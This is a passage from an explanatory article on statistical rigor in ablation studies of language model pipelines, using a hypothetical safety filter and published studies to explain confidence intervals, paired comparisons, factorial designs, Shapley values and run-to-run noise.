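# Statistical rigor in ablation studies of language model pipelines and their safety components

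## What an ablation study claims

In an ablation study, researchers remove or switch off one part of a system, measure the system again, and attribute the change in its score to the missing part. Many products built on large language models are pipelines, which combine one or more model calls with other parts, such as filters, search tools or reviewing steps. A component is any part that a developer can remove, replace or switch off. An ablation compares the pipeline's results with and without a component, and the configurations compared are called the arms of the experiment.

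A language model pipeline can answer the same question differently on a second run, so its score can change even when no component is removed. This makes it difficult to distinguish the effect of removing a component from ordinary variation between runs. Attributing a change in score to the missing component would be fairly safe if the pipeline always gave the same output for the same input.

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin *ablatus*, "carried away". In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and watched which abilities disappeared. According to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), neuroscientists have removed tissue to learn its function for over two hundred years, more recently to find which structures serve which kinds of memory. They learned to distrust a plain before-and-after comparison because inserting the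 instrument itself damages tissue. A careful experimenter therefore gives some animals a sham lesion, inserting the instrument without running a current, and uses them as the comparison group. The counterpart in a pipeline experiment is the null comparison, which runs two arms that differ in nothing that affects the score to show how large a difference chance produces.

Allen Newell brought the term "ablation" into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding. Speech understanding programs, such as the one presented in *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973), combined several separate sources of knowledge. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), Newell argued that engineers often do not know what each part of a system contributes, even when they designed every part themselves. People now use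 the term for almost any experiment that shows a gain, including the tuning of settings. Hütten and colleagues add that researchers often run ablations in retrospect, to justify a module they have already chosen. Those researchers have a stake in the result and considerable freedom in how they run the test.

Ablations are routine in language research. To build *ABGEN*, a benchmark in which models design ablation studies, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted 1,500 examples from 807 papers from six months of 2024, each with at least two ablation studies. They divided each study into an objective, an experimental process and a discussion of results. They rated new designs on importance, faithfulness to the research context and soundness, which they defined as a consistent description that another researcher could replicate. Their definitions do not cover how many items or repeated runs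 an experiment needs.

### A filter, a model and a critic

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with three components. A safety filter, also called a guardrail, checks every request and blocks any it classifies as harmful. (Other safety filters check answers.) An answering model drafts a reply to each request that passes. In the critic stage, a model reviews the draft and accepts, rejects or revises it.

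The company wants to know whether the filter is worth keeping, so it assembles a test set of 400 requests, 200 harmful and 200 harmless. A grader, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, scores every answer. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that end in an answer graded harmful. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the pipeline refuses. The company needs both rates because a filter that blocked everything would reduce the unsafe-answer rate to zero but would also refuse every harmless request.

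Without the filter, 14 of the 200 harmful requests get an unsafe answer, or 7 percent. With it, 6 do, or 3 percent. Item by item, the same results look like this:

| | Unsafe with the filter | Safe with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without the filter | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Safe without the filter | 2 | 184 | 186 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The filter cannot have caused the two requests to turn unsafe when the company added it, because it can block a request but cannot make the model's reply worse. Either the model drafted a different answer on the second run, the critic passed a draft it would have stopped before, or the grader scored similar answers differently. Chance can just as easily turn an unsafe result safe, so a couple of the ten apparent successes are probably also due to chance.

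The company and its numbers are hypothetical, but published studies make similar comparisons. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a decision model named Jev around a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev estimated the probability that each request was harmful. The pipeline blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For requests in between, Jev also scored the model's answer, and the pipeline withheld answers that scored 0.5 or more. The ablation switched off this review of answers. Compared with the ablated pipeline, the full pipeline answered seven fewer harmful prompts (40 instead of 47, out of 720) and refused six more harmless ones (10 instead of 4, out of 250).

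### How much chance is in 14 and 6

A measured rate is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as random draws from a much larger population of similar items that nobody has seen. Another draw of 200 harmful requests would give a somewhat different count. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a share *p* measured on *n* items it is

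$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *n* = 200, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points without the filter (*p* = 0.07) and about 1.2 points with it (*p* = 0.03). A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The interval runs from 3.5 to 10.5 percent without the filter and from 0.6 to 5.4 percent with it. The formula is less accurate for the filtered rate, which is based on only six unsafe answers. The Wilson interval, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari use for their rates, is more accurate for small counts and gives 1.4 to 6.4 percent.

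The company cares about the effect size, which is the size of the difference between the arms, here 4 percentage points. This is also a relative fall of 57 percent, which sounds more impressive but doesn't show that only a handful of requests changed. If the company treats the arms as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.2 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference then runs from just below zero to a little over 8 points. On these figures, the filter might do nothing or might remove more unsafe answers than the company thinks.

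The p-value is another way to express this uncertainty. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the filter had no effect, and here it is about 0.07. People often misread it as the probability that the filter has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is just short of significant. A paired comparison, which uses the item-by-item table, is the better test for these data, and the discussion of small test sets includes the calculation.

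A test can produce a false positive, which means finding an effect that does not exist, or a false negative, which means missing one that does. A company that tested many useless components at the 0.05 threshold would get false positives for about 5 percent of them. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative for an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. In the example, if the filter really did lower the rate from 7 to 3 percent, the separate-samples test on 200 requests would detect the drop a little less than half the time.

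Published test sets are often smaller still. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares a rule-based legal program with three frontier language models, and two of its tasks have only 25 and 47 cases. With 80 percent power, the comparison can detect accuracy differences no smaller than about 20 percentage points on the first task and about 14 on the second. Few safety components could add even 14 points when tested on a model that already refuses most harmful requests, so a finding of "no significant difference" on test sets this small gives little evidence about whether a component works.

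### What "the filter works" can mean

Given the results of 14 and 6, the company may want to write that the filter works. Readers could take that to mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that unsafe answers fell on this test, that the filter caused the fall, or that the fall will hold in use.

The easiest claim to defend is that unsafe answers fell on this test, from 14 to 6. With one run per arm, that claim covers only those two runs. A claim about how the pipeline usually performs on these 200 requests needs more runs, but not other requests. NIST's *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy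 are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The intervals calculated above for the filter are for generalized accuracy. If a study does not name its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, readers have to guess which kind of interval it reports.

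To show that the filter caused the fall, a study needs two arms that differ only in the filter. If the model's provider shipped an update between the two runs, the comparison measures the combined effect of the update and the filter. Cognetti and Krishnamachari avoided this problem by generating and storing one answer per prompt, then working out what each configuration would have delivered from those same answers, so the seven extra blocks can only come from the review. Because the reviewer could only withhold answers, the number of prompts answered could not rise and was almost certain to fall. The informative results are therefore the size of the fall and the six harmless prompts whose answers the review withheld. The hypothetical company can easily check its own result against the filter's log. If the filter blocked only seven of the ten requests that became safe, the other three changed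 for some other reason.

The strongest claim by far is that the fall in harmful answers will hold in use, and a test set alone cannot support it. Users send requests unlike the ones in the test, and some rephrase a blocked request until it passes. Results can differ widely even between two published test sets. With the same settings, Cognetti and Krishnamachari's pipeline answered 3 of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench (0.6 percent) and 37 of 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest (18.5 percent), a set that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate in a product unless the product's users write like one of the two sets. In a March 2026 publication on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST similarly wrote that tests before release are valuable but that there is a growing need to monitor systems in real-world settings too.

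Official guidance does not yet help much with safety components. A 2026 NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluations describes its practices as preliminary. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that evaluate advanced AI, excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals.

The fall from 14 to 6 has several possible explanations besides the company's. The answering model samples its words at random, and it may have drawn safer answers in the run with the filter. The 200 requests may happen to be a kind that this filter catches. The wording of the requests or the model's instructions may favour one arm, and rephrasing could shrink the gap. The grader may have marked harmless answers as unsafe, or missed unsafe ones, more often in one arm than in the other. The company may have tried a dozen filters, thresholds or test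 sets and reported the best, in which case the analysis should correct for the number of tests. Or another component may have caused the fall, such as a critic whose instructions someone tightened at the same time.

Most of these are visible in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's data, partly because they looked for them. Their grader checked for 14 refusal phrases and counted any other response that reached the user as an answer. When a co-author read a random sample of 40 answers that the unprotected model had given to harmful prompts, six were safe. Selection also affected the results. With thresholds tuned on the full set of prompts to refuse at most 4 percent of harmless ones, the version with answer review answered 3.9 percent of harmful prompts, against 4.6 percent for a simple filter on requests. This advantage disappeared when they tuned both versions on 60 percent of the prompts, with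 a 10 percent limit on refusals, and tested them on the rest. Both then answered 2.8 percent of harmful prompts and refused 14 percent of harmless ones, and the best version with answer review sent no answers to review. The answering model also provides some protection itself. It left 193 of the 720 harmful prompts unanswered without any filter, so a filter that blocks only those prompts adds no protection.

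## What removing a component measures

The company left the critic on when it switched off the filter, so the comparison shows what the filter adds to a pipeline that already has a critic. The filter's effect on its own can be very different.

To define the possible estimands exactly, let $N$ be the full set of $k$ components and $S$ any subset of it. Let $v(S)$ be the pipeline's average score when only the components in $S$ are on, so that $v(\varnothing)$ is the score of the bare model. The removal loss of component $i$ is the fall in score when a developer takes it out of the full pipeline:

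$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The addition gain is the rise in score when a developer adds the component to the bare model:

$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

The Shapley value averages the component's contribution over all the subsets it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. If a developer adds components one at a time in random order, the fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ are already in place when the developer adds $i$. Shapley values always add up to the total improvement, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, while removal losses and addition gains usually do not.

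A company deciding whether to drop a filter from its current product needs the removal loss. If it is choosing a first safeguard for a bare model, it needs the addition gain. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit among the parts of a system, but it is the wrong measure for either decision because it averages over many pipelines the company doesn't plan to run.

### Two components that do the same job

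Suppose the company's bare model handles 80 percent of harmful requests safely. Adding either the filter or the critic raises this to 96 percent. Because they catch the same requests, adding both also gives 96 percent.

Removing either the filter or the critic alone leaves the rate of unsafe answers at 4 percent. An ablation that removes one component at a time would therefore make both look useless, and a company that then dropped both would see the rate rise to 20 percent. Adding either component to a pipeline with neither lowers the rate by 16 points, so summing the two gains gives 32 points, twice the real improvement. The component added first contributes 16 points and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 8 points.

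Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose instead that the filter only flags suspicious requests and the critic only acts on flags, so that neither does anything alone. Both addition gains are now zero and both removal losses are 16 points, but the Shapley values are still 8 each. The interaction between components $a$ and $b$ distinguishes the two cases:

$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

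It is −16 when the components duplicate each other and +16 when they depend on each other.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the same problem for a model's inputs: removing correlated features one at a time can give each almost no credit, even if they matter together. In safety pipelines the overlap is often deliberate, since the second layer is there for cases where the first fails. A removal loss of zero then means only that the other layer made up for the missing one on this test. Once the company drops the filter, the critic's removal loss jumps from 0 to 16 points, and the old ablation no longer describes the product. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an ablation result is conditional on the configuration from which the component was removed. The model's own refusals are another overlapping layer, and the section on safety filters separates them from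 the filter's refusals.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, provide a real case. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a computer can check. It can use error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for names in Lean's mathematical library, and drafts from a specialised translation model. The score is the share of 400 theorems for which the translation compiled and a judge rated it faithful. Their published scores give these contributions, in percentage points:

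| Component | Addition gain | Removal loss | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | 41.5 | 24.5 | 32.5 |
| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 | 7.0 |
| Draft translations | 4.75 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

Search adds 13.25 points to the bare model but only 1.75 to an agent that already has the other two tools, probably because search and the compiler use the same installation of Lean, and compiler errors also show when a name is wrong. Search also reduced the number of compiler calls. Without draft translations, the agent made 1,496 calls when it had no search and 1,050 when it did, a drop of about 30 percent. A developer who looked only at how much accuracy fell when search was removed would miss this saving and discard the tool.

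Components are also hard to rank by how much removing them lowers the score. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an autonomous research agent, reports that removing any one of four components significantly lowered the score on 30 matched comparisons. No two of the drops differed significantly, so the data do not show which component matters most.

### Testing combinations

The table above required a full factorial design, which tests all $2^k$ subsets of the components (eight for Zhang and colleagues). The usual summary is the main effect, which is the average score of the configurations that include a component minus the average of those that do not. Unlike the Shapley value, which gives equal weight to each subset size, the main effect gives equal weight to each subset. The choice between them makes little difference here. Zhang and colleagues report main effects of 32.3 points for compiler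 feedback, 6.8 for search and 0.9 for draft translations.

Each extra component doubles the number of configurations to test, so five components need 32 and ten need 1,024. Much of that effort goes into estimating effects that are usually small. The course notes *Fractional factorial designs* point out that in an experiment with five components, half the configurations are used to estimate interactions among three or more components. When there are too many subsets to list, researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders of the components. *SkillShapley* (2026) offers some evidence that Shapley values can be worth the extra computation. It treats each step in a set of written instructions for an agent as a component. On three sets short enough for exact calculation, deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered performance faster than deleting those with the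 largest removal losses.

A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen part of the full set, and a half-fraction runs half of it. The saving comes at the price of confounding, which means that one comparison measures two effects at once. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the simplest example: if a chemist changes the temperature and the catalyst together in every run, no analysis can tell which one changed the yield. A good fraction confounds the effects that matter with ones that are probably negligible. Statisticians grade fractions by "resolution". The designs for four components compare as follows:

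| Design | Configurations | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline and four single removals | 5 | The four removal losses | A useless component and one that another component can replace |
| Half-fraction, resolution IV | 8 | Main effects and two-component interactions | One two-component interaction and another; main effects and three-component interactions |
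| Full factorial | 16 | All main effects and interactions | Nothing, apart from chance |

With five components, a half-fraction of 16 configurations can reach resolution V. According to *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025), this resolution also separates the two-component interactions from each other.

Fractional designs also use data efficiently. In the eight-configuration design, each main effect compares the average of four configurations with the average of the other four, while a single removal compares only two configurations. If all the scores are equally noisy and independent, the main effect estimate has a quarter of the variance of the single-removal estimate. To match that precision, the five-configuration design would need four times as many runs per configuration, or 20 runs for every 8 in the eight-configuration design.

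*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the eight-configuration fraction to test a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground fluids and rock. The agent has four optional components, which are semantic search of the documentation (retrieval), a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file (the stop hook), a validator the agent can call while it works, and a page of notes in its prompt (memory). The configurations were the bare agent, all six pairs of components and the full set. Each configuration ran three times on each of 17 tasks, for 408 runs instead of the 816 a full factorial would need. Each file was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched a reference.

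Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on average, and the other three main effects were within about 0.011 of zero. The bare agent already scored 0.910, so there was little room for improvement. The four configurations in which retrieval and the stop hook are both on or both off scored 0.010 lower on average than the other four. But the validator and memory are also both on or both off in exactly those four configurations, so the difference could come from either pair's interaction, and the fractional design can't separate them.

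One way to check a fraction with little extra compute is to run one of the configurations it left out. Ho and colleagues ran the one with the stop hook, validator and memory but not retrieval. The main effects alone predict a score of 0.923, and it scored 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs, reasonably close to the prediction. This configuration also gives the removal loss of retrieval, which none of the original eight could. Removing retrieval from the full agent raised its score from 0.885 to 0.911.

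The design was less informative on ten harder tasks, where the agent had the most room to improve. The score on these tasks rose from 0.720 for the bare agent to 0.783 with every component except retrieval. Ho and colleagues cannot divide that gain among the four components, because they ran only some of the configurations on these tasks and none of the original ones with retrieval. The main effects also changed with the simulator. When they repeated the eight configurations on 30 tasks for OpenFOAM, a fluid flow simulator, the stop hook added 0.168 to the score and the other components added almost nothing, though each configuration ran only once.

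### Liu's 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), the most complete study of this kind, tested all 32 subsets of five components that developers often add to agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of text in the prompt. In the main setting, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Liu ran every subset with one random seed, the number that starts the model's random sampling, and repeated 16 of them with ten seeds.

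Over ten seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the full system averaged 0.177. Tool use alone scored higher on eight of the ten seeds. Liu's main finding is broader, that in every setting some smaller subset of components matched or beat the full system.

That headline is weak evidence because it compares the best of 31 subsets with a single full system. If all 32 configurations were equally good, some subset would still beat the full system by chance in about 97 percent of experiments. The winning subset also varied. On school mathematics problems, tool use with reasoning and reflection did best, scoring 0.43 against 0.24 for the full system. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, the best subset scored 0.441 and the full system 0.372. Tool use alone scored slightly below the full system in both experiments, at 0.22 and 0.369. Both experiments used one seed.

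The ten-seed results from the main setting show how much luck there was in the first ranking:

| Components switched on | First seed | Mean of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tool use, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Tool use, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| Tool use, planning, reasoning | 0.147 | 0.181 |

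The three highest scores on the first seed all fell, and the two lowest rose. This is regression to the mean, because the top score in a long list is usually due partly to luck, which a new run does not repeat. But tool use alone still scored higher than the full system, and the difference remains just significant (p = 0.046) without the seed on which Liu first saw it. This gives reasonable support to the narrower claim that this small model does better on these questions with tool use alone than with all five components. Adding just one of memory, planning or reasoning to tool use lowered the ten-seed average by less than 0.02, and none of those differences was significant. The section on multiple comparisons recalculates Liu's tests.

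On Claude Haiku 4.5, a much stronger model, the differences almost disappeared. Liu ran eight configurations on one seed and reports that all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, with tool use alone at 0.396 and the full system at 0.398. (Liu also reports that memory lowered one of these scores by 5 percent, a drop too large for that range.) Liu's explanation is that unnecessary components reduce a more capable model's performance less. One seed is not enough to establish that, but pipelines built on current models probably behave more like the Haiku pipeline than the Llama one.

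Liu draws two conclusions about interactions that are hard to reconcile. One comes from fitting a model without any interactions:

$$f(S) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $w_i$ is its fixed contribution. This model explains 91.6 percent of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raises that to 93.7 percent but makes the model worse at predicting configurations left out of the fit. Liu infers that developers can assess each component independently. But Liu also reports that a component's effect can change sign depending on which others are on. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tool use alone, and raised it by 0.094 when added to tool use, planning and reflection. Liu therefore concludes that no general ranking of components can be reliable.

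Neither conclusion is secure. The good fit comes mostly from tool use. On the first seed, subsets with tool use averaged 0.204 and subsets without it averaged 0.043, and this difference alone explains 86 percent of the variance. The other four components together add less than 6 percentage points, so the fit is weak evidence about whether they interact. With only 32 noisy scores, adding ten interaction terms could easily make predictions worse even if some of the interactions were real.

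The sign changes also come from the first seed. Over ten seeds, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by only 0.018. The gain of 0.094 depended on the configuration that scored 0.254 on the first seed but averaged 0.170. Reasoning and reflection together still did better than their separate effects on tool use would predict, but that surplus shrank from 0.126 to 0.045. An interaction may well exist, but Liu's data do not establish that any component's effect changes sign.

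Shapley values are subject to the same noise. Liu calculated them from the first seed and found −0.016 for memory. Removing memory from the full system raised the score from 0.210 to 0.254 on that seed, but lowered it from 0.177 to 0.170 over ten seeds. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that some of the properties that define Shapley values can fail when a model samples its outputs. For example, a component that does nothing should have a value of exactly zero, but separate random runs will rarely produce that result.

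### What takes the component's place

Liu's largest Shapley value on HotpotQA, 0.177 for tool use, is also hard to interpret because the tool-use text contains the command for submitting a final answer. An agent without that text loses both its search tools and the standard way to answer. Removing a component removes all its functions, including those its name doesn't suggest, and what the experimenter replaces it with determines which of these functions the ablation measures.

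The simplest way to ablate a component is to delete it and put nothing in its place. This shows how the pipeline would perform if it were shipped without the component, though the remaining parts may adapt to the loss. *PublicAgent* (2025) tests a multi-agent system for analysing public data by removing one specialist agent at a time and letting the coordinating agent do the specialist's work. The drop in quality therefore measures how much better the specialist was than the coordinator at the same job. Removing a critic also removes a model call, so tests of critic stages need controls that use equal compute.

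Deleting a block of instructions also shortens the prompt, and length alone can affect a model. Replacing the block with a dummy of equal length holds length constant. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested instruction files that a model had written for tasks such as cleaning data and writing database queries. The dummy was a file about setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real file and a length within 1 percent of it. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3 percent with no file, 66.9 percent with the dummy and 67.5 percent with the real file. The real file's pass rate was 0.6 points higher than the dummy's, with a 95 percent interval from −2.2 to 3.4, so the test detected no benefit from the file's content.

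Huang calls the office-supply file a control rather than a harmless placebo, because irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does. If the dummy file had hurt performance badly, the real file would have looked useful merely because it was less distracting. Including an arm with no file guards against that mistake. *PsyAgent* (2026) uses the same three arms to test a system that gives a model a personality profile. Accuracy was 72.18 with the profile, 55.73 with mismatched text of almost the same length and 55.21 with the profile removed. The shorter prompt therefore cannot explain the drop, although the mismatched text may have added contradictory cues.

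The dummy must also leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Liu replaced components with meaningless padding to test whether longer prompts explained the harm from extra components. F1 was 0.024 with padding in place of four components, compared with 0.177 with the real ones. Scores that low are typical of Liu's subsets without tool use, which suggests that the padding had also replaced tool use. If so, the control shows again that the agent needs its tools, but leaves open whether the length of the other components did any harm. A better control would keep tool use and replace only the other components with padding.

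Replacing a component with a simpler rule, instead of only removing it, tests whether the component is worth using over that rule. *LocalLSTC* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface and uses a model to summarise each step. Its ablation replaces the summaries with a raw log, so the comparison measures what the model adds to the log. A company could likewise replace its filter with a list of banned words. If the two block the same harmful requests, this comparison will show no effect, even though removing the filter without a replacement would show a large one.

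Sometimes the important question is which of a component's functions the pipeline needs. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by querying databases. One of its tools translates a structured request into SQL, the database language. The translated query was also the agent's only source of the real table and column names, so the researchers added an arm that replaced the translator with a tool that only looked up those names.

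On 197 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, three runs each, the agent succeeded 64.8 percent of the time with the translator, 58.2 percent with nothing in its place and 83.1 percent with the lookup. In the ordinary ablation, the translator's benefit is 6.6 points, which is not significant (p = 0.07). The lookup arm shows that this figure combines two large, opposing effects. Seeing the names raised the success rate by 24.9 points, and having the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3.

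Khoeurn and colleagues then replaced the names in another set of databases with meaningless codes, so that the agent could no longer guess them. Removing the translator cut the agent's success rate from 76.8 to 22.2 percent, which in an ordinary ablation would have made the translator look indispensable. But the lookup still outperformed the translator by 8.4 points. The gap is partly due to the particular translator tested, which could not handle every request and required a more complicated format than the lookup did.

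A safety filter can affect results in two ways if it both blocks requests and passes its risk score to the answering model. Switching it off removes both the block and the score. An additional arm in which the model still receives the score but the filter never blocks would show how much of the effect comes from each.

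## Variation between runs of the same pipeline

When the company added the filter, the responses to two harmful requests changed from safe to unsafe by chance. Before attributing the fall from 14 to 6 to the filter, the company needs to know how large a difference such chance changes could produce and how much uncertainty its choice of requests adds.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose the company sent one harmful request to its pipeline thousands of times. The share of unsafe answers would settle at some value $x_i$, the expected score of item $i$. A single run gives a score $s_i$ of 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe), which differs from $x_i$ by a random amount with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Miller uses this to split the variance of an average score over $n$ items into two parts:

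$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}_{\text{prediction noise}}\Bigr)$$

Data noise exists because items differ in their expected scores, so a different draw of items would give a different average. Prediction noise exists because the same pipeline answers the same item differently on different runs. An unsafe-answer rate of 7 percent could be pure data noise, if the pipeline always fails on the same 7 percent of requests and never on the others, or pure prediction noise, if it fails 7 percent of the time on every request. The total variance per item is 0.07 × 0.93 in both cases, so the usual standard error for a single run covers both kinds of noise, but one run isn't enough to estimate each separately.

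Running every item $K$ times and averaging the results divides the prediction noise by $K$ and leaves the data noise as it was:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\Bigr)$$

In Miller's worked example, the expected scores of the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data noise is then 1/12 and the prediction noise 1/6, so $K$ runs reduce the variance to $(1 + 2/K)/3$ of its single-run value. Two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half. More runs can never remove more than two-thirds, so any reduction beyond that requires more items.

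Counting repeated answers as new items is a mistake. Ten runs of 200 requests produce 2,000 answers, and using *n* = 2,000 in the standard error formula gives 0.6 percentage points for a failure rate of 7 percent. But if the pipeline fails on the same 14 requests every time, the other nine runs add no information and the standard error is still 1.8 points. The correct method is to average each request's ten scores and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

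The same data can be used to estimate each part separately. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computes the variance among the $K$ scores of each item (dividing by $K-1$) and averages it over the items to get the prediction noise. The variance of the item averages overstates the data noise, because each average still contains some prediction noise, so Wang subtracts the prediction noise divided by $K$. In a comparison of two models on the mathematics test MATH500 with five runs per item, omitting this correction made the estimate of data noise wrong by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 items.

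### Comparing the arms item by item

An ablation runs both arms on the same items, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. For arms $A$ and $B$, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive when both arms tend to do badly on the same items, and it removes more variance the more they agree. An unpaired comparison omits this term. The covariance depends only on the expected scores because the random parts of two separate runs are unrelated.

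To calculate the paired standard error, an analyst subtracts one arm's score from the other's on every item, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt{n}$. In the company's results, the difference is 1 for ten requests, −1 for two and 0 for the other 188. That gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 when the company treats the arms as separate samples. (With only 12 changed requests, an exact test is safer than an interval built from this figure.)

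When the expected scores in the two arms have equal variances, pairing removes a share of the data noise equal to the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's example has this correlation but mistakenly gives the reduction as a third. Its figures give 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which is half of 1/6.) The arms of an ablation share a model and most of their components, so the correlation should often be much higher than 0.5. Most of the data noise then cancels, leaving mainly prediction noise, which repeated runs can reduce.

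Wang measured how much this helps, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two models that solve about half the problems is, in percentage points:

| | One run per item | Many runs, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 | 8 |
| Paired | 8 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing and averaging each help a little alone, because each leaves one kind of noise in place. Together they reduce the smallest detectable difference to about a third to a fifth of its original size.

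In most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than data noise when the comparison was paired. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Wang's closest match to an ablation compared two models, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. There the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

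All of Wang's tests score answers as correct or incorrect, so the pattern may not hold for safety. A model that refuses most harmful requests every time has little prediction noise on them, and if a filter catches only one kind of request, its effect depends heavily on which requests are in the test. Averaging over enough runs makes even a difference between 60 and 61 percent statistically significant, but the company still has to decide whether a difference of that size matters.

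Some experiments can remove prediction noise without extra runs by reusing the same stored answers in every arm, as in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study. The random part of each answer then cancels out when the arms are compared. This works only for components that act after the model has answered. If a component changes the prompt, the model has to answer again. Using the same random seed in both arms is a poor substitute for reusing answers, because the same random numbers will select different words.

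### Error bars that cover only the runs

Many researchers run a benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores as their error bar. Every run uses the same items, so this measures prediction noise but omits data noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for confidence intervals of this kind. In Wang's simplest example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeated runs would give error bars of zero width. But if the models' successes are independent, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since each model's score has a standard deviation of about five.

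An interval that leaves out data noise can be much too narrow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs. An interval based only on the variation between those ten runs would extend about 0.6 points to either side. The standard formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run on 500 tasks, and most of that is data noise. An interval for the ten-run average that includes data noise would extend about 3.6 points to either side.

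The narrow interval is correct for what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and the wide one for generalized accuracy. In a paired comparison of two arms, much of the extra width would cancel.

The standard deviation of a few total scores is unreliable even as a measure of prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, Wang's item-level estimate had about one five-hundredth of the variance of an estimate based on the five totals. However, the item-level method assumes that the random changes on different items are unrelated, so a shift that affects a whole run, such as a model update between runs, will show up only in the totals.

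### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

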